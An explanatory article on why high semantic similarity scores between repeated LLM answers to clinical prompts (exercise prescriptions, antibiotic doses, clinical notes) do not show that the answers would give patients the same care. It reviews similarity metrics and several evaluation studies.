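# Why high semantic similarity between LLM outputs does not imply clinical equivalence

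## What similarity scores measure and what clinical equivalence requires

A semantic similarity score estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Researchers who test large language models (LLMs) on medical questions often use these scores to check consistency. They send a model the same prompt many times, use a second, smaller model to convert each answer into a list of numbers, and measure how close the lists are to one another. A high score does not guarantee that the patient would get the same care whichever answer came up, because two answers can share nearly every word and still differ on a dose or an exercise intensity.

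Two exercise prescriptions for the same 68-year-old woman could both call for thirty minutes of walking, five days a week, with the same warm-up and the same advice to stop if she feels dizzy. But one could set the target at 50% of her maximum heart rate (%HRmax) and the other at 70%. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (Lee, 2026) identifies this shift as one that a similarity score may miss.

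The usual rule of thumb estimates maximum heart rate as 220 minus age, which gives her 152 beats per minute. Fifty percent of that is 76, a resting heart rate for many adults, and 70 percent is about 106. The two plans are otherwise identical, but their target heart rates differ by about 30 beats per minute.

The rule gives an average for a given age, and real maximums are often ten or more beats higher or lower. Other formulas give different results. *Sprint-Intensity Arm Interval Training May Improve Cardiorespiratory Fitness and Cardiometabolic Health*, a case report on arm exercise for children with mobility disabilities, used the Tanaka equation, 208 − 0.7 × age, to set live heart-rate targets. For the 68-year-old, that equation gives a maximum of about 160 and targets of 80 and 112.

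Medication is a bigger problem. Beta-blockers and some other drugs for high blood pressure slow the heart and lower the maximum rate it can reach, so 220 minus age overestimates the maximum for people who take them. One of Lee's hypothetical patients is a 68-year-old woman on blood-pressure medication. If a drug of this kind held her true maximum at 125, a target of 106 would be 85% of it, which is hard exercise. Clinicians usually set exercise intensity for such patients by how hard the effort feels. The two plans would still differ by the same ratio, because 70% of any maximum is 1.4 times 50% of it.

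### Intensity bands

Exercise professionals organise a prescription under four headings, abbreviated FITT. *Comprehensiveness, Accuracy, and Readability of Exercise Recommendations Provided by an AI-Based Chatbot* (Zaleski, 2024) defines them as frequency (how often?), intensity (how hard?), time (how long?) and type (what kind?). The two walking plans differ only in intensity.

Intensity is also awkward to compare because people express it in several units. One is the percentage of maximum heart rate. Another is the rating of perceived exertion (RPE), a person's own report of effort on the Borg scale, which runs from 6 (no exertion) to 20 (maximal exertion). A third is the metabolic equivalent (MET), which expresses the energy used in an activity as a multiple of the energy used sitting quietly. By convention, one MET is 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body mass per minute, or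 1 kilocalorie per kilogram per hour (Craighead, Simonsen and colleagues, 2026, *Contemporary concepts in ‘exercise as medicine’ and related fields*). A 70-kilogram person on a 5-MET walk therefore uses about 350 kilocalories an hour. For lifting weights, the common unit is the percentage of the one-repetition maximum (%1RM), where the maximum is the heaviest load the person can lift once.

Lee sorted prescriptions into three levels with these cut-offs:

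| Level | %HRmax | RPE (6–20) | METs | %1RM (resistance exercise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 64 | below 12 | below 3 | below 50 |
| Moderate | 64–76 | 12–13 | 3–5.9 | 50–69 |
| High | 77 and above | 14 and above | 6 and above | 70 and above |

*The effect of physical activity on fertility*, a short review, has a similar table that also describes how each level feels. At the lowest level, talking is easy. At the moderate level, such as a brisk walk, people sweat a little and can speak only in short sentences. At the vigorous level, they can say only a word or two at a time. By Lee's cut-offs, the first walking plan is low intensity and the second is moderate.

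Lee's sources for the aerobic criteria include *Physical activity and exercise intensity terminology* (Bishop, Beck and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement from the American College of Sports Medicine (ACSM) and Exercise and Sport Science Australia (ESSA) that aims to standardise the terms. It proposes five intensities (very low, low, moderate, high and very high) and five matching descriptions of effort, from very easy to very hard. It advises against "light" and "heavy" because readers may think those words refer only to loads. Lee's three labels fit this vocabulary, with the two extreme categories merged into the ones next to them.

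Agreeing on the names of the categories does not determine which category a given percentage of maximum heart rate belongs in. In *What is a Vigorous Workout Anyway?*, the health company NiaHealth reports that the joint statement ties its categories to metabolic thresholds, the points at which exercise begins to disturb the body's internal balance and then to overwhelm it. NiaHealth describes a study of 565 adults in which the first threshold varied between people from 2 to 13 METs. A fixed heart-rate band is therefore a convenient simplification.

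Published reviews define exercise intensity differently, even when they cite the same source. The network meta-analysis *Comparative effectiveness of exercise modalities and doses on carotid-femoral pulse wave velocity*, which concerns arterial stiffness, uses the same heart-rate and lifting bands as Lee and credits them to the ACSM. Another network meta-analysis, *Non-pharmacological interventions for blood pressure management in hypertensive patients*, also credits the ACSM, but it defines low intensity as 50% of maximum heart rate or less, moderate as 55–69%, and high as 70% or more, which makes the second walking plan high-intensity exercise.

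The size of a numeric change doesn't determine its clinical importance, which depends on a standard that somebody has to choose. Raising the woman's target from 50% to 60% adds about 15 beats a minute but leaves her in Lee's low band. Raising it from 62% to 66% adds only 6 beats but moves her from low to moderate. Under the blood-pressure bands, the 15-beat change crosses a boundary and the 6-beat change does not.

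The 64% boundary matters because people base decisions on it, even though nothing special happens in her heart at that point. Zaleski notes that the ACSM recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate aerobic exercise a week for healthy adults. Under Lee's bands, five half-hour walks a week at 66% meet that minimum exactly, while the same walks at 62% don't count toward it.

### Clinical equivalence

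Here, two outputs are clinically equivalent if acting on either would give the patient the same care, within an accepted tolerance.

Action means what the patient or clinician would do. Changing the greeting, reordering the paragraphs or completely rewording the text does not by itself change the action. "Aerobic exercise at 64–76% of maximum heart rate" and "walk fast enough that you can only speak in short sentences" share almost no words, but a patient following either would do moderate exercise. In the walking plans, nearly all the words match but the exercise differs.

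Tolerance is the amount of difference that a clinician would accept, and it must be set before two outputs can be compared. One way to set it is as a distance, such as 10 percentage points of maximum heart rate. Under that rule, 50% matches 60% and 60% matches 70%, but 50% does not match 70%. An evaluator with twenty outputs therefore cannot just check each one against its neighbour, and must also compare the lowest and highest values. Fixed bands avoid this problem, but they can separate values as close as 63% and 64%. For some items the sensible tolerance is zero. For example, a plan that forbids exercise during chest pain should not match one that omits the warning.

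Similarity, consistency and correctness are easy to confuse with clinical equivalence. A similarity score describes how close two texts are according to a particular scoring model, so it changes with the model. Consistency describes a set of answers to one prompt. Lee defines it as the degree of similarity across repeated outputs and treats it as a measurable proxy for reproducibility. Correctness has to be judged against a standard outside the outputs.

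In Zaleski's March 2023 study of ChatGPT, two reviewers measured correctness by comparing the chatbot's exercise advice for 26 populations with the ACSM's guidelines. They judged 146 of the 161 items present (90.7%) to be accurate. One error was advising people with fibromyalgia to do aerobic exercise five more days a week than recommended. If a chatbot gave this advice twenty times, its answers would be clinically equivalent to one another but all wrong. Two correct answers can also fail to be clinically equivalent when a guideline allows more than one plan.

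### From text to vector

The scores come from a different line of research, on comparing sentences by computer. Lee measured similarity with a model of the Sentence-BERT (SBERT) type. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) built the original SBERT by modifying BERT, an earlier neural network for processing text.

An SBERT model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens, so "rate" in "heart rate" gets a different vector from "rate" in "interest rate". Finally, the model combines the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, called the sentence embedding. This step is called pooling, and by default SBERT does it by averaging the token vectors.

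The embedding has the same number of values however long the text is. Lee used Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, a small model for encoding sentences and short paragraphs. According to Hugging Face, it has six layers and produces 384 values per text. It then rescales the vector to length 1. By default, it drops anything beyond the first 256 word pieces.

Averaging alone does not produce a useful embedding. Reimers and Gurevych tested this on seven datasets in which people had rated how related pairs of sentences were, from 0 to 5. With averaged BERT vectors, the rank correlation between computed similarity and human rating was 54.81, where 100 is perfect. An older method that averages fixed word vectors and ignores context scored 61.32.

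So they trained the network further, running the two sentences of each pair through two copies of BERT with identical weights (a siamese network) to get embeddings u and v. A small classifier took u, v and the absolute difference |u − v| and predicted whether the first sentence entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each wrong prediction adjusted the shared weights. After one pass through about a million labelled pairs, the average correlation rose to 74.89 for the smaller version of the model. This is a large gain, but it is a gain in agreement with people's ratings of general relatedness. In one of the seven datasets, the STS benchmark, the sentences came from captions, news and forums.

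### Cosine similarity

Once each text is a vector, comparing two texts takes one line of arithmetic. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching coordinates. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

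The vectors u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2) have a dot product of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each has length √9 = 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 27 degrees. Doubling u to (2, 4, 4) doesn't change the score, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. With the original u and v = (2, −2, 1), the dot product is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so the vectors are perpendicular and the similarity is zero.

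The calculation is the same with 384 coordinates, but a reader can no longer interpret the coordinates. None of them stands for heart rate or dose, and a score of 0.89 doesn't show which part of the text kept it from being 1.

### BERTScore

BERTScore skips the pooling step and compares the texts token by token. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to grade machine translations and image captions against a reference text written by a person. Suppose the reference has k tokens with vectors x₁ to xₖ and the candidate has m tokens with vectors y₁ to yₘ, all of length 1, so that the dot product of any two equals their cosine similarity. Then:

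Recall: R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Precision: P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

BERTScore: F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall is the average similarity between each reference token and the candidate token most similar to it. Precision is the average similarity between each candidate token and the reference token most similar to it. For example, suppose a reference has two tokens and a candidate has three. The first reference token has similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 to the candidate tokens, and the second has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6. Recall is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, precision is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.77, and F1 is about 0.81. An optional setting gives rare tokens more weight than common ones.

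Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version. They paired random sentences a million times, took the average score b of these unrelated pairs as a baseline, and replaced each score R with (R − b)/(1 − b). If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.95 would become 0.67. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order but may change how similar a reader thinks the texts are.

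### Why evaluators use these scores

Researchers use embedding similarity partly because it is fast to compute. To find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences, the original BERT has to process nearly 50 million pairs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at about 65 hours on a modern graphics processor of the time. SBERT encodes each sentence once, which takes about 5 seconds in total, and the cosine comparisons add a hundredth of a second. Studies of repeated answers compare fewer texts, but the number of pairs still grows much faster than the number of outputs. Twenty outputs make 190 pairs, and a clinician who spent two minutes on each pair would need more than six hours for a single patient scenario.

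The other reason is that the scores stay high when a sentence is paraphrased, while scores from older metrics drop. Zhang and colleagues give the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU, a standard translation metric that counts shared runs of words, ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter means the same thing. LLMs rarely phrase an answer the same way twice, so a word-counting metric would make their answers look inconsistent even when the meaning stayed the same. Evaluators wanted a measure that overlooks wording, and embeddings do this better. Medical researchers now use them to grade answers as well as to check consistency. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, combined BERTScore with two other metrics to score how well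 LLMs correct mistakes in clinical notes.

Much of the case for these scores, however, rests on how well they rank texts. Reimers and Gurevych judged SBERT by rank correlation. *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a page in the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, which runs such models, describes the highest-scoring pairs as the most similar. To turn a score into a verdict of "same" or "different", the evaluator has to supply a cut-off, which ranking does not require. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), for example, an answer passes when its BERTScore against the reference reaches a threshold τ and fails otherwise. Under such a rule, the verdict on the two walking plans would depend on whether swapping "50" for "70" lowers the score below τ. No step in the calculation connects τ to 64% of maximum heart rate, or to any other limit a clinician would recognise.

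## Repeated answers to the same clinical prompt

The example of a heart-rate target that moves from 50% to 70% comes from a study by Lee, who asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a 12-week exercise programme for each of six hypothetical patients, 20 times per patient. The prompt stayed the same throughout. It asked for aerobic, resistance, balance and flexibility exercise, along with contraindications and precautions. It also asked for aerobic intensity as RPE or heart rate and resistance intensity as %1RM.

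Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stripped greetings, closing remarks and formatting from the 120 outputs, and Lee checked 18 of them by hand for lost content. Lee then computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of outputs for the same patient, 190 pairs per patient. Claude also classified each programme's intensity in weeks 1 to 4 as low, moderate or high, or as unclassifiable if the intensity described fitted none of these bands.

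| Patient | Mean similarity (lowest and highest pair) | Aerobic intensity, 20 outputs | Resistance intensity, 20 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 55, type 2 diabetes and obesity | 0.887 (0.780, 0.974) | 19 low, 1 moderate | 15 low, 3 moderate, 2 unclassifiable |
| Woman, 70, knee osteoarthritis and an earlier fall | 0.933 (0.863, 0.981) | 18 low, 2 moderate | 17 low, 3 unclassifiable |
| Man, 60, recovering from colon cancer surgery | 0.939 (0.877, 0.988) | 20 low | 15 low, 1 moderate, 4 unclassifiable |
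| Woman, 68, hypertension, type 2 diabetes and obesity | 0.895 (0.771, 0.966) | 20 low | 15 low, 5 unclassifiable |
| Healthy woman, 28, wants to lose fat | 0.891 (0.752, 0.970) | 20 moderate | 19 moderate, 1 high |
| Healthy man, 30, wants to build muscle | 0.879 (0.726, 0.973) | 17 moderate, 3 high | 14 moderate, 6 high |

Lee concluded that the text was stable because mean similarities ranged from 0.879 to 0.939. Aerobic intensity was also fairly stable, with 90–100% of the programmes for the four patients with medical conditions falling in the low band. Resistance intensity was less stable, and 10–25% of those patients' programmes had no classifiable resistance intensity even though the prompt asked for %1RM. Weekly frequency also varied. For each of the four patients, the most common pattern (aerobic exercise three or four times a week and resistance exercise twice) appeared in only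 45–50% of the outputs.

Lee also had Claude look for contraindications, precautions, instructions to monitor symptoms, and warnings about when to stop. All 120 programmes contained all four. This is a weak test of consistency, because the prompt asked for contraindications and precautions by name, and any sentence of the right kind counted, so two programmes could both pass with entirely different warnings. The average amount of safety text ranged from 27 sentences for the healthy woman to 61 for the 68-year-old with three conditions.

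### Similar programmes in different intensity bands

Lee gives the shift from 50% to 70% only as an illustration and did not find a pair of outputs that differed this way. If Claude's labels are right, this shift can't have happened for the 68-year-old woman, because all 20 of her programmes were in the low band and 70% is moderate. Her target could still have moved from 50% to 60% without leaving the low band.

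The table does contain some evidence of the same kind, though. Two of the knee patient's 20 programmes prescribed moderate aerobic exercise and 18 prescribed low, so 2 × 18 = 36 of her 190 pairs prescribe different bands. The lowest similarity for any of her pairs was 0.863, so an evaluator with a cut-off of 0.85 would have passed all 36.

The healthy man's 20 programmes split more evenly on resistance training intensity. Six had him lifting at 70% of his one-repetition maximum or more and 14 at 50–69%, so 84 of the 190 pairs disagreed. His lowest-scoring pair had a similarity of 0.726, so there is a weaker guarantee here that the disagreeing pairs were highly similar. Experienced lifters can train well in either range, so a clinician might accept some of these differences.

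Outputs for patients with higher average similarity also do not consistently agree more on intensity. The man recovering from cancer had the highest mean similarity, 0.939, yet 79 of his 190 pairs had different resistance labels if "unclassifiable" counts as a label. The healthy woman had a mean of 0.891 and 19 such pairs. With six patients, this is only suggestive.

These results do not establish that similarity scores fail to reflect a change of band. The 36 disagreeing pairs might be the knee patient's lowest-scoring pairs, in which case the score did reflect the difference and only the cut-off was wrong, or they might be scattered through the range of scores. To find out, Lee would have had to compare each pair's similarity with the difference between its two heart-rate targets, but the paper reports the two kinds of result separately. The band labels also don't show how far apart the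 two targets were.

### Temperature zero and duplicated text

Lee ran the first study at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how freely an LLM chooses its words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score z, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the model is about to write a heart-rate target and only two tokens are possible, "50" with a score of 2 and "70" with a score of 1. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%, so repeated runs will often disagree. At T = 0.2, the probability of "50" rises above 99%. At T = 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text each time.

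Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, repeated the experiment with three models at temperature 0. Each model again wrote 20 programmes for each of the same patients, giving 360 across the three models. Lee also counted the distinct texts. The table gives the intensity labels for the four patients with medical conditions (80 programmes per model).

| Model | Mean similarity | Distinct texts out of 120 | Aerobic intensity, 80 outputs | Resistance intensity, 80 outputs |
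|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 120 (100%) | 67 low, 12 moderate, 1 unclassifiable | 79 low, 1 moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 33 (27.5%) | 54 low, 5 moderate, 21 unclassifiable | 54 low, 26 unclassifiable |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.903 | 84 (70%) | 77 low, 1 moderate, 2 unclassifiable | 78 low, 2 moderate |

GPT-4.1 never produced the same text twice, even at temperature 0. Lee attributes such variation to the servers that run the models. The servers process requests in batches of varying size, which causes tiny rounding differences. These can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

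GPT-4.1 and Gemini have almost the same average similarity, for quite different reasons. Two identical texts have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, so every duplicate pulls the average up. If a fraction d of the pairs are identical and the remaining pairs average s, the mean is

mean = d + (1 − d) × s

Gemini wrote only two distinct programmes for the knee patient in 20 attempts. Lee reports a mean similarity of 0.984 and a standard deviation of 0.048, which is possible only if one programme appeared 19 times and the other once. Of the 190 pairs, 171 (90%) were therefore identical, with a similarity of 1, and 19 compared the two different programmes. For the mean to be 0.984, the similarity between those two programmes must be about 0.84, which is lower than for any pair of the knee patient's programmes in the first study. GPT-4.1's mean similarity for this patient was also 0.984, but its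 20 texts were all different.

Two word-for-word identical prescriptions are clinically equivalent, and a clinic might prefer a model that repeats itself. But an evaluator learns much less from duplicates than from the same number of distinct outputs, and the average similarity hides the one programme in 20 that differs. The amount of duplication can also change from run to run. When Lee repeated the knee scenario, Gemini produced 11 distinct texts instead of two.

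Lee suggests that Gemini's repetition may mean its prescriptions do not change with the patient's details. The experiment cannot test this, because each set of 20 programmes was for a single patient whose details stayed the same.

Gemini's 20 programmes for the 68-year-old woman with three conditions had a mean similarity of 0.946. In 17 of them, Claude could not classify the resistance intensity. Nearly all of those 17 lacked a usable %1RM figure, which the prompt had asked for. Neither the similarity score nor the safety wording reflected this omission, and Gemini averaged 3.99 out of 4 on the safety categories across all six patients.

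The 17 programmes resembled one another in what they left out, so this case is an example of consistent incompleteness. It does not show that two programmes with a high score gave her different exercise. The 20 outputs contained only five distinct texts, so the 17 failures are copies of a handful of programmes. The classification rules for resistance exercise mention only %1RM. A programme that prescribed lifting at an RPE of 11 might therefore have counted as unclassifiable, although Lee accepts RPE as a proper way to prescribe resistance exercise and a trainer could follow it.

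GPT-4.1 had higher similarity than Claude for all four patients with medical conditions, but it also put 12 of their 80 programmes in the moderate aerobic band, against one for Claude. Each model wrote 20 programmes per patient. However the 12 were distributed, GPT-4.1 produced at least 84 same-patient pairs in which one programme was low and the other moderate, while Claude produced at most 19. GPT-4.1's programmes for these patients were therefore more similar to one another than Claude's but agreed less on aerobic intensity.

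### Baselines, independence and the judge

Neither study reports how similar the outputs for different patients are, which would help a reader interpret a score of 0.9. Every programme was written from the same instructions, so programmes for different people share exercise types, guideline language and a good deal of safety advice. If a programme for the knee patient and one for the healthy 30-year-old man typically scored 0.85 against each other, an average of 0.88 among the man's own programmes would be little evidence that they agreed. Lee had all the texts needed for this calculation but reports similarity only within each patient.

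*Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) shows how much such a baseline can matter, although it concerns a different kind of score. The researchers turned LLMs' diagnostic reasoning into graphs and measured their similarity. Similar cases scored 0.875 and dissimilar cases 0.881 on the mix of recurring patterns in a graph, and 0.976 and 0.977 on reasoning depth. Because the scores were so close, the researchers concluded that these components probably captured the shared prompt and vocabulary. Nobody has shown that SBERT scores for exercise programmes behave this way, but the published figures can't rule it out.

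The statistical tests in both Lee studies also overstate the evidence. In the first, Lee reports a significant difference in similarity between patients (p < 0.001). The test treats the 1,140 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only 120 programmes, each of which appears in 19 pairs. One unusual programme can therefore lower 19 scores, as one of Gemini's did for the knee patient. Resampling whole programmes and recomputing the pairs each time would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

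Claude assigned all the intensity labels, and Lee did not check them against an expert's. Claude also cleaned the texts beforehand, and in the three-model study it judged its own programmes along with the others. Lee argues that fixed criteria leave less room for bias, which is reasonable when a programme states "60% of maximum heart rate" but less reassuring when it states "light effort" and Claude has to estimate the intensity.

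The similarity scores may not reflect the full text of each programme, because the embedding model processes only 256 word pieces by default and a 12-week programme is usually much longer.

### Disagreement among experts

Specialists can check the judge, but they may not agree with one another. In *AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions for At-Risk Populations* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), three experts with doctorates in sports medicine or clinical exercise science rated 45 programmes written by Gemini 2.5. The model wrote five programmes from each of three versions of the prompt for each of the first three patients in Lee's table. The experts scored each programme from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, including safety, feasibility and guideline alignment.

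Choi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the things rated rather than differences between raters and random error. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The ICC for the average of the three experts' total scores was 0.139 (95% confidence interval −0.350 to 0.482). By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a single expert's score would have a reliability of about 0.05.

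An expert who scored a programme high on one quality tended to score it high on the others, and Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how closely a set of items are related) was above 0.92 for all three experts. But their standards differed. For the knee patient's programmes under the most structured prompt, two experts gave average scores of 4.20 and 4.12, and the third gave 2.96. Their comments suggest that the scores differed because some put strict observance of contraindications first, while others cared more about whether the patient could follow the plan and progress.

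The experts agreed least on how specifically a programme stated its frequency, intensity, time, type, volume and progression, which is the quality most relevant to the present question. The ICC for that item was −0.432, meaning less agreement than chance would produce. The ICC for consistency across repetitions was 0.152, but the experts probably could not rate this item well, because the researchers hid which programmes were repeats.

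These figures should be read with care, because an ICC falls when the rated items are similar and there is little real variation for raters to agree about. Here, the average for each combination of patient and prompt lay between 3.33 and 3.91. Three raters are also too few for a stable estimate. The experts graded the quality of one programme at a time, and nobody asked them whether two programmes would give the patient the same exercise. They might have readily agreed that 50% and 70% of maximum heart rate are different. The study does suggest that an overall expert score is a poor reference for checking either a judge or a similarity measure.

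### Antibiotic doses in kidney failure

A drug dose leaves less room for interpretation. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three hypothetical patients whose kidneys had suddenly failed. They asked about cefepime for a 25-year-old woman who was not on dialysis and an 11-year-old boy on continuous dialysis, and about meropenem for a 2-year-old girl on continuous dialysis at a very high flow rate. Kidneys and dialysis machines both remove these drugs from the blood, so the right dose depends heavily on how well the patient's kidneys work and how much dialysis the patient receives.

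Both drugs work while their concentration stays above the minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest level that stops the bacteria from growing. The prompts asked for a regimen that would keep the unbound drug above one and four times the MIC at all times. Too little drug lets the infection continue, and too much can be toxic to the nervous system, particularly with cefepime.

Six investigators each put all three cases to all six chatbots between July and September 2025. They compared the maintenance dose in each first answer with a dose the team had agreed on beforehand from the literature, and gave it one of three grades:

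- **Concordant:** the same dose, interval and infusion time.
- **Partial:** the same total daily dose, but a different interval or infusion time.
- **Discordant:** a different total daily dose.

The middle grade reflects how these antibiotics work. Two grams once a day and one gram every 12 hours give the same daily total, but the second regimen keeps the concentration above the target for longer. Comparing only daily totals would miss this difference. The bottom grade, however, is very broad, covering both a dose 10% too high and one ten times too high.

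To measure consistency, each investigator also gave one chatbot each case three times, using a new browser session each time. Hambrick and colleagues counted how many of the three possible pairs of answers matched. They also calculated the gap between the highest and lowest daily dose as a percentage of the lowest. Under this formula, answers of 200 mg and 2,000 mg differ by 900%.

| Chatbot | Concordance with the literature | Matching pairs out of 3, on average | Variation in daily dose, on average |
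|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 94.3% | 2.25 | 50% |
| Claude | 69.3% | 0.25 | 108% |
| Copilot | 69.3% | 1.5 | 126% |
| Perplexity | 69.3% | 1.5 | 263% |
| ChatGPT | 50% | 0.5 | 469% |
| Gemini | 27.9% | 0.75 | 248% |

Across individual cases, the variation ranged from 0 to 1,000%. At 1,000%, the same person asked the same chatbot the same question and got one daily dose that was 11 times another.

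How often a dose changes is separate from how much it changes. Claude almost never gave the same regimen twice, but its doses stayed closer together than those of most other chatbots. It sometimes declined to give a dose, and the percentage excludes those answers. Perplexity gave matching answers half the time, but when its answers differed, the doses could be far apart. An evaluator who counted only matches would rank Perplexity well above Claude.

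Apart from the dose, much of the advice hardly changed. There were 108 sets of answers, each made up of a first reply and a follow-up explanation. In 98% of them, the chatbot recommended drug monitoring, which means measuring the drug's level in the patient's blood and adjusting the dose. All 108 mentioned the efficacy target, and 88% mentioned toxicity. So a clinician could have received several answers that named the same drug, target and precaution but gave very different doses.

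Hambrick and colleagues did not measure embedding similarity, so nobody knows how these answers would have scored, although this looks like a case where the score would be high and misleading. The chatbots may have explained their doses in very different ways, since some used equations and others cited studies. The target was also in the prompt, so it is unsurprising that every answer included it. The 108 answers came from six different users, while the dose variation came from one user's three repeats per chatbot, so the two sets of figures do not describe the same pairs of texts.

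In one of Claude's answers, a misplaced decimal point changed the dose tenfold while barely changing the text. Claude recommended 320–400 mg of meropenem a day for the 10-kilogram girl, then restated this as 13–17 mg per kilogram per hour instead of 1.3–1.7. The daily dose was also too low, since the literature supports 80–120 mg per kilogram a day, or 800–1,200 mg for her.

The study is small, with three cases and one user repeating the prompts on each chatbot, and Hambrick and colleagues call it exploratory. They tested free versions from the summer of 2025 and expect later versions to give different results. The study is still good evidence that repeated answers can differ by a clinically serious amount.

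### High similarity read as paraphrase

Researchers who do measure similarity on repeated medical texts often treat a high score as proof that only the wording has changed. *Consistency evaluation protocol* sets out a procedure much like Lee's, with the same embedding model and five outputs per input, and makes it a rule to interpret scores near 1 as a sign that the outputs mean nearly the same thing.

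Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs reliable?*, gave 12 models the transcripts of 112 role-played doctor's visits and had each model write the note for each visit ten times at temperature 0. The share of identical pairs of notes ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, but BERTScore, a measure of semantic similarity, was above 96% for every model. Carandang and colleagues concluded that the notes kept their meaning even when the wording differed, and suggested that the similarity score alone might be enough to measure stability.

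That may be true of most of the content, but Carandang and colleagues did not check it. In one sample visit from the dataset, the doctor prescribes 5 mg of oxycodone, a strong opioid, every six to eight hours for a kidney stone. Neither the similarity score nor the count of identical notes shows whether ten notes for that visit all gave the 5 mg dose. The researchers list expert evaluation as future work.

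A model can produce the same note repeatedly and still differ from experts. Llama 3.2-1B, the smallest model they tested, had a median of 100% identical notes and therefore perfect similarity between them. But its notes were the least similar to those written by experts, at 80.5% compared with 87.3% for the best model.

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested five models on 100 consumer health questions, asking each question ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model, 76–99% of the answers were unique, but the average BERTScore between repeats was 0.94–0.97. Buskila concludes that the variation was overwhelmingly paraphrase.

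Buskila's example supports this for one type of question. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, explained the bleeding disorder afibrinogenemia in ten different wordings with a similarity of 0.98, and the excerpts from its answers do not contradict each other. But a definition has few numbers to get wrong. Half of the 100 questions came from a collection about medicines that includes dosing, and Buskila did not compare the doses across repeats.

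Buskila adds two cautions. Embedding scores have a high floor, so a score like 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, and the results describe variation in output, which is not direct evidence of clinical consistency. The comparison with reference answers supports the first caution. All five models' answers scored 0.84 to 0.85 against the reference, too close to distinguish the models. An LLM judge scored the same answers for correctness and safety and gave averages from 0.45 to 0.76.

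The figures in these papers are also hard to compare. Lee describes the 0.879–0.939 range as in line with the results of Carandang and colleagues, but Lee's figures are cosines between sentence embeddings and Carandang's are BERTScores. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) rescale cosine similarity as (cosine + 1)/2 in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. On their scale, Lee's lowest average of 0.879 would become 0.94, and two perpendicular vectors would score 0.5 instead of 0.

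The similarity score also depends on how the text is converted to vectors. In *Evaluating the Accuracy, Usefulness, and Safety of ChatGPT for Caregivers Seeking Information*, which concerns a neck condition in infants, answers from two runs of the same questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with weighted word counts and 0.92 with sentence embeddings. The researchers took the higher figure as evidence that the meaning was stable. That may be right, but a score that stays high when the wording changes could also stay high when a number changes, and comparing the two averages cannot show which happened.

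Taşkırdı, Şenbaykal Yiğit and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Providing Information on Pediatric Inborn Errors of Immunity*, came closer to a real test by combining a similarity measure with an expert reading of the same answers. They asked ChatGPT-4o 20 questions about inherited immune disorders in children, three times each. Average similarity was 86% for questions from professionals and 87% for questions from families, and the researchers called reproducibility high. But three specialists found clinically meaningful inconsistencies between the repeated answers to 3 of the 20 questions.

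The average similarity did not reveal the problem in 15% of the questions. The specialists were looking for any meaningful variation, so the differences they found may not have involved numbers. Those three questions may also have had low similarity scores that averaging over all 20 hid, in which case the fault would lie in the averaging rather than the similarity measure. The sample is small, but it shows that a set of answers can have high average similarity and still contain clinically important disagreement.

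### Stable answers and correct answers

Some studies compare the models' decisions instead of measuring text similarity. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* presented each of four difficult hospital cases to several models five times, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* had each model recommend treatment four times for 107 cases of liver, pancreatic or bile-duct cancer. On average, the later recommendations differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro and 30.2% for GPT-4o.

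These percentages are easier to act on than a cosine similarity of 0.9 because they measure how often a patient would have received a different recommendation. However, they depend on which parts of an answer were chosen in advance to count as the recommendation, and two answers that both recommend chemotherapy could still differ in the dose.

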